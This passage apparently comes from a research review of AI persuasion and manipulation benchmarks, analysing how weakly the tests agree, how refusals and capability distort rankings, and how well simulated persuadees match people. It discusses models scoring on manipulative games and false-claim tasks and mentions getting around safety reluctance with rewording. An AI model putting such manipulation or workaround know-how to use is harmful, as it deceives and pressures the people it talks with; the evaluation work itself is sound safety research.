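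Across the eight tests that gave repeatable results, the average correlation between two tests was 0.25. If scores roughly follow bell curves, two tests with that correlation rank a pair of models in the same order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The two most correlated tests had a correlation of 0.73, which corresponds to the same order about 77% of the time.

Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests, about as many as would be expected if each test's winner were drawn at random from the fifteen.

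The limited agreement between the tests came mostly from the weaker models, which usually ranked near the bottom. Among the ten models the researchers ran on their own computers, the average correlation was 0.35. Safety policies are mainly about frontier models, and among the five tested (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5), the average correlation was 0.00.

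Noise probably doesn't explain the low average correlation. Dementaviciute and colleagues measured noise by repeatedly splitting each test's items into two random halves and checking whether both halves ranked the models alike. Reliabilities were between 0.82 and 0.99 for eight of the tests. Even the least reliable pair of these (0.82 and 0.90) should correlate at about 0.86 if both tests measured the same ability, by the formula used for the petition experiments. Correcting for noise raises the average only from 0.25 to 0.29.

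The ninth test, Mislead Debate, had a reliability of 0.74, partly because the researchers had capped the length of each message. Removing the cap raised the reliability to 0.93 but changed the order of the models almost completely, with the new ranking correlating with the old one at only 0.21.

Noise is harder to rule out as the reason the tests disagree on the five frontier models. Reliability depends on how much the models differ, and these five probably differ less than the full fifteen. If a test has a reliability of 0.90 across all fifteen, a tenth of the variance in its scores is noise. If the variance in true scores is only a third as large among the five, the reliability among them is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. That drop alone wouldn't eliminate strong agreement between tests, but five models are very few, and the tests might have agreed better on a different five.

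### Headroom on a five-point scale

The Subjective Opinion test comes from Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me If You Can*. In their version, the persuadee states its opinion of a claim, from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support), then argues with the persuader and answers again at the end. A rise counts as a share of the distance to 5, and a fall as a share of the distance to 1:

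- if the answer rises: (final − starting) / (5 − starting)
- if it falls: (final − starting) / (starting − 1)

An unchanged answer scores 0. This is the physics teachers' fix for normalised gain.

| Starting answer | Final answer | Shift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | +1 | 1/1 = 1.0 |
| 1 | 3 | +2 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | +1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | −1/3 = −0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1/1 = −1.0 |

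A persuader scores twice as much for moving a persuadee that already agreed one step further as for moving one from complete opposition to neutral. Bozdag and colleagues chose the formula because they wanted to compare persuadees as well as persuaders. Different persuadees start from different answers, and those that start lower would otherwise have more room to raise the score.

The weighting matters in practice because the persuadees' starting answers averaged around 3 but clustered at 2 and 4. If half the claims start at 2 and half at 4, a persuader that moves every 2 to a 4 and leaves the 4s alone has an average shift of 1 point and a score of 0.33. Another persuader moves every 4 to a 5 and leaves the 2s alone. It never changes which side the persuadee is on, and its average shift is only 0.5 points, but it gets a higher score of 0.5.

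All fifteen models argued the same 100 claims with the same persuadee, so none should have benefited much from easier starting attitudes, but which claims count most still depends on the formula.

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) uses the same formula to supplement a coarser three-answer score (support, neutral or oppose). When a persuadee moves from strong to mild opposition, the coarser score stays the same, but the headroom formula gives 0.25.

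Of all the tests, Subjective Opinion correlated most closely with general capability. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran all fifteen models on one benchmark of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions, then combined the results into one score. This score had a correlation of 0.90 with the Subjective Opinion ranking, higher than the correlation between any two persuasion tests. Its correlations with the other four rational tests were between 0.50 and 0.65. The correlation was 0.58 for MakeMeSay, −0.04 for MakeMePay and −0.57 for False Claim.

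Two tests can therefore correlate because capable models score higher on both. Subjective Opinion correlates with capability at 0.90 and Reduce Meat at 0.63, so capability alone would produce a correlation of about 0.90 × 0.63 = 0.57 between them. The actual correlation was 0.56, and it fell to −0.01 once the researchers removed the influence of capability. Across all eight tests, removing capability lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15. More capable models may really argue better, so the 0.90 correlation doesn't make Subjective Opinion a bad test. But a developer could have predicted most of its ranking from the two benchmarks without running any conversations.

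### Refusals change who looks dangerous

Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five rational tests and among the bottom two on all three reliable manipulative tests. It refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every game of MakeMePay. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that has no effect. Zero is the lowest possible score in these two games, so a model that refuses to play ranks with the models that are worst at them.

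There is no standard rule for handling refusals. Of the seven academic studies behind the tests, five don't mention them, one treats them as failed conversations and one reports them as a separate safety result.

Leaving out refusals and empty replies raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of that rise came from removing Claude Fable 5.1 from the MakeMeSay ranking. The model refused to play, so there are no games to score and its ability at the game remains unknown.

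Models can also decline without openly refusing. In False Claim, a model has to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer to a factual question. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim, much as GPT-5.2 had argued against conspiracy theories it was told to promote. When GPT-5.6 Sol argued as asked, the persuadee gave the false answer 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with an invented model that declines 12% of the time, the lowest rate in the study, and succeeds at the median rate when it argues as asked. This assumes that a paragraph never works if the model declined to argue for the false answer.

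| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Argues as asked | 36% | 88% |
| Succeeds when it argues as asked | 91% | 63% |
| Succeeds overall | 33% | 55% |

The invented model looks more dangerous on the overall score and less dangerous on the middle row. The overall score is the relevant one when ordinary users make this request of the released model. The middle row is closer to what someone would get if they found a wording that gets around the model's reluctance, or had a copy without the safety training.

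The 91% may overestimate what GPT-5.6 Sol could do across all the claims. The model may have argued as asked mainly where the falsehood was hard to spot, and GPT-4.1-mini may also accept those claims most easily. Comparing models only on questions where all of them argued as asked would be fairer, but few questions might remain, because Claude Fable 5.1 declined 84% of the time, directly or indirectly.

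Still, the original ranking clearly depends on how willing each model was to argue for the false claim. The more often a model declined, the lower it scored (a correlation of −0.81), and more capable models declined more often (0.76). When the researchers counted only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, the test's average correlation with the other seven rose from −0.26 to 0.38. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced the test, also found low scores among capable models and attributed them to safety training.

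Developers can separate ability from willingness by testing a model before its final safety training, as OpenAI did. Outside researchers usually have only the released version. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend that these researchers report refusals, including indirect ones, separately from success.

Which models are most willing to manipulate also depends on the setting. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, counted how often six models manipulated others in six settings, from negotiations to office-style tasks, with instructions that either required honesty or permitted manipulation. The average rank correlation between settings was 0.055. Each correlation is very imprecise because it is based on only six models, but the result gives no reason to expect a model that rarely manipulates in one setting to manipulate rarely in another.

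### The kind of task or the kind of score?

The nine tests use different tasks and different scoring methods, and either could explain why their results disagree. Dementaviciute and colleagues tried eighteen ways of grouping the eight reliable tests and checked whether tests agreed more within groups than between them.

| Grouping | Correlation within groups | Correlation between groups | Gap | Gap without refusals |
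|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational or manipulative task | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Relative or absolute score | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Conversation or single text | 0.16 | 0.37 | −0.21 | −0.21 |

A relative score measures a change or a comparison with a reference text, while an absolute score, such as dollars received, involves no comparison. The kind of task separates the tests better than the kind of score does. The five rational tests correlate at 0.56 with each other, and the three manipulative ones at only 0.03. Capability and refusals seem to explain much of the gap between the two kinds of task. The gap falls to 0.13 when the researchers remove capability and to 0.16 when they leave out refusals.

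None of the eighteen groupings is statistically significant after correction for the number tried. This was nearly inevitable with only eight tests. There are 35 ways to divide eight tests into two groups of four, so the lowest possible p-value for such a split is 1/35, or 0.029. The split between relative and absolute scoring had that p-value, and the correction raised it to 0.32. For the split between rational and manipulative tasks, the correction raised the p-value from 0.036 to 0.39.

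The two groupings are also almost the same. All four tests with relative scores are rational, and the four with absolute scores are the three manipulative ones plus Benign Request. The groupings differ on only one test, so the way of scoring could still matter. Researchers could check this by scoring the same conversations both ways, for example by reporting the persuadee's final opinion as well as the share of headroom gained.

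### Do simulated persuadees start where people start?

A headroom score depends on a believable starting attitude, which models are poor at supplying. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on three topics before and after they read three Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each person from a profile of demographic details and personality traits. When the models had to guess the starting attitude, all six gave too few extreme answers, and their final answers were also wrong on average.

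The models did better when they received the person's real starting attitude. Five of the six then showed no significant overall bias, though their individual predictions still missed by 0.64 to 0.82 points on the five-point scale. The models also changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Leaving out demographics and personality had no consistent effect, so the simplest way to improve a simulated test may be to copy starting attitudes from a survey.

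Most of the nine tests don't ask the persuadee model to imitate a particular person, so its starting attitude is whatever it answers. Bozdag and colleagues repeatedly asked five persuadee models for their opinions, and four of them gave almost the same answer each time. But on 25% to 43% of claims, that usual answer differed from the starting score in the test. Part of a recorded change could therefore come from an unusual first answer. This matters little for comparing persuaders that face identical first answers, as they did in this study, but it makes the size of a single score less trustworthy.

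### Do they saturate and yield as people do?

A simulated persuadee can also create a ceiling effect by agreeing too readily. In Benign Request, GPT-4.1-mini accepted almost every request until the researchers told it to resist. That instruction was in the original study's code but not in the prompt printed in the paper, so anyone who rebuilt the test from the paper alone would reproduce this problem. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) describes a similar problem in debates, where models conceded the user's arguments from the first turn, which left little room for their positions to shift further.

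How stubborn the persuadee is can also affect the ranking. Reduce Meat uses one persona that is easy to persuade and one that is hard, and the rankings of the fifteen models under the two personas correlate at −0.30. Each ranking uses only 40 conversations per model, so the negative sign may be due to chance, but the two rankings clearly don't agree strongly, which the combined score doesn't show.

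Some persuadees change their answers without any persuasion. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), a Llama model most often changed its stance and kept the new one when the persuader used no persuasive tactic. Simulated tests therefore also need a comparison condition, such as a neutral conversation, which costs almost nothing because there are no human participants to pay.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models with people argument by argument. It used 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other hadn't. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

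The models also made mistakes in opposite directions. By design, exactly half of the replies had succeeded with a person, but GLM-4.7 accepted 33% of all the replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 80%. A persuader could therefore seem weak or overwhelming depending on which model played the persuadee.

The Reddit labels are imperfect, since a good reply may fail because the poster never read it or another reply had already convinced them. But the models' errors weren't all random. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply used words that weren't in the original post, while models were less likely to. A persuader that brings in new arguments may therefore do worse against a simulated persuadee than against a person.

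Real people can also lose patience. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real purchase outcomes and found that the simulators couldn't represent the drop in willingness among the particular people whose willingness fell. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people and the models they talked with changed their stance less often as a conversation went on, and the decline was steeper for people. Tests that allow ten or fifteen rounds may therefore reward persistence more than people would.

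A better simulator could learn from people's answers during a conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) collected such data by asking people for their opinion after every message. The persuader argued for the claim if the person started at 50 or below, and against it otherwise, so opinions always had at least half the scale left to move. This avoids most ceiling effects, but it also means that regression to the mean always moves answers in the persuader's direction. A simulator trained on raw changes would therefore learn to yield slightly too easily, unless its makers subtracted the change in a comparison group.

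### How much human validation exists

Researchers have mostly checked the parts of these tests that judge text. In Rationale, GPT-4o agreed with 77% of 211 human verdicts about which of two texts was more persuasive. Those verdicts measure only perceived effectiveness, not whether the texts changed anyone's opinion.

Bozdag and colleagues had people read 125 simulated conversations and estimate the persuadee's stance at each turn. The readers agreed with the persuadee's report 76% of the time on whether it was for, against or neutral, so the stance it reports usually fits what it wrote. In one exception, Claude 3 Haiku had to argue that a watched pot never boils. It retreated to the claim that the wait only feels longer, and the persuadee reported complete support. When asked again about the original claim, the persuadee completely opposed it. The researchers catch this kind of false success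 by having the persuadee give a final decision on the original wording.

Changing the persuadee also had only a moderate effect on the rankings. Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two tests with a small Claude model in place of GPT-4.1-mini, and the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. This agreement is limited reassurance, because two simulated persuadees can share the same mistake. Chen and colleagues found that models agree with one another much more than with people.

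The most useful check would be to have the same models argue with both people and a simulated persuadee, then compare the two rankings. This is possible even for the games, since *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) ran a version of MakeMePay with human participants, although its aim was to test whether a training exercise made them harder to persuade. Bozdag and colleagues' test allows a small comparison of this kind. It ranked Claude 3 Opus above Claude 3 Haiku, and Haiku above Claude 2, the same order as in Anthropic's experiment with people, but a random ranking of three models would match that order one time in six.
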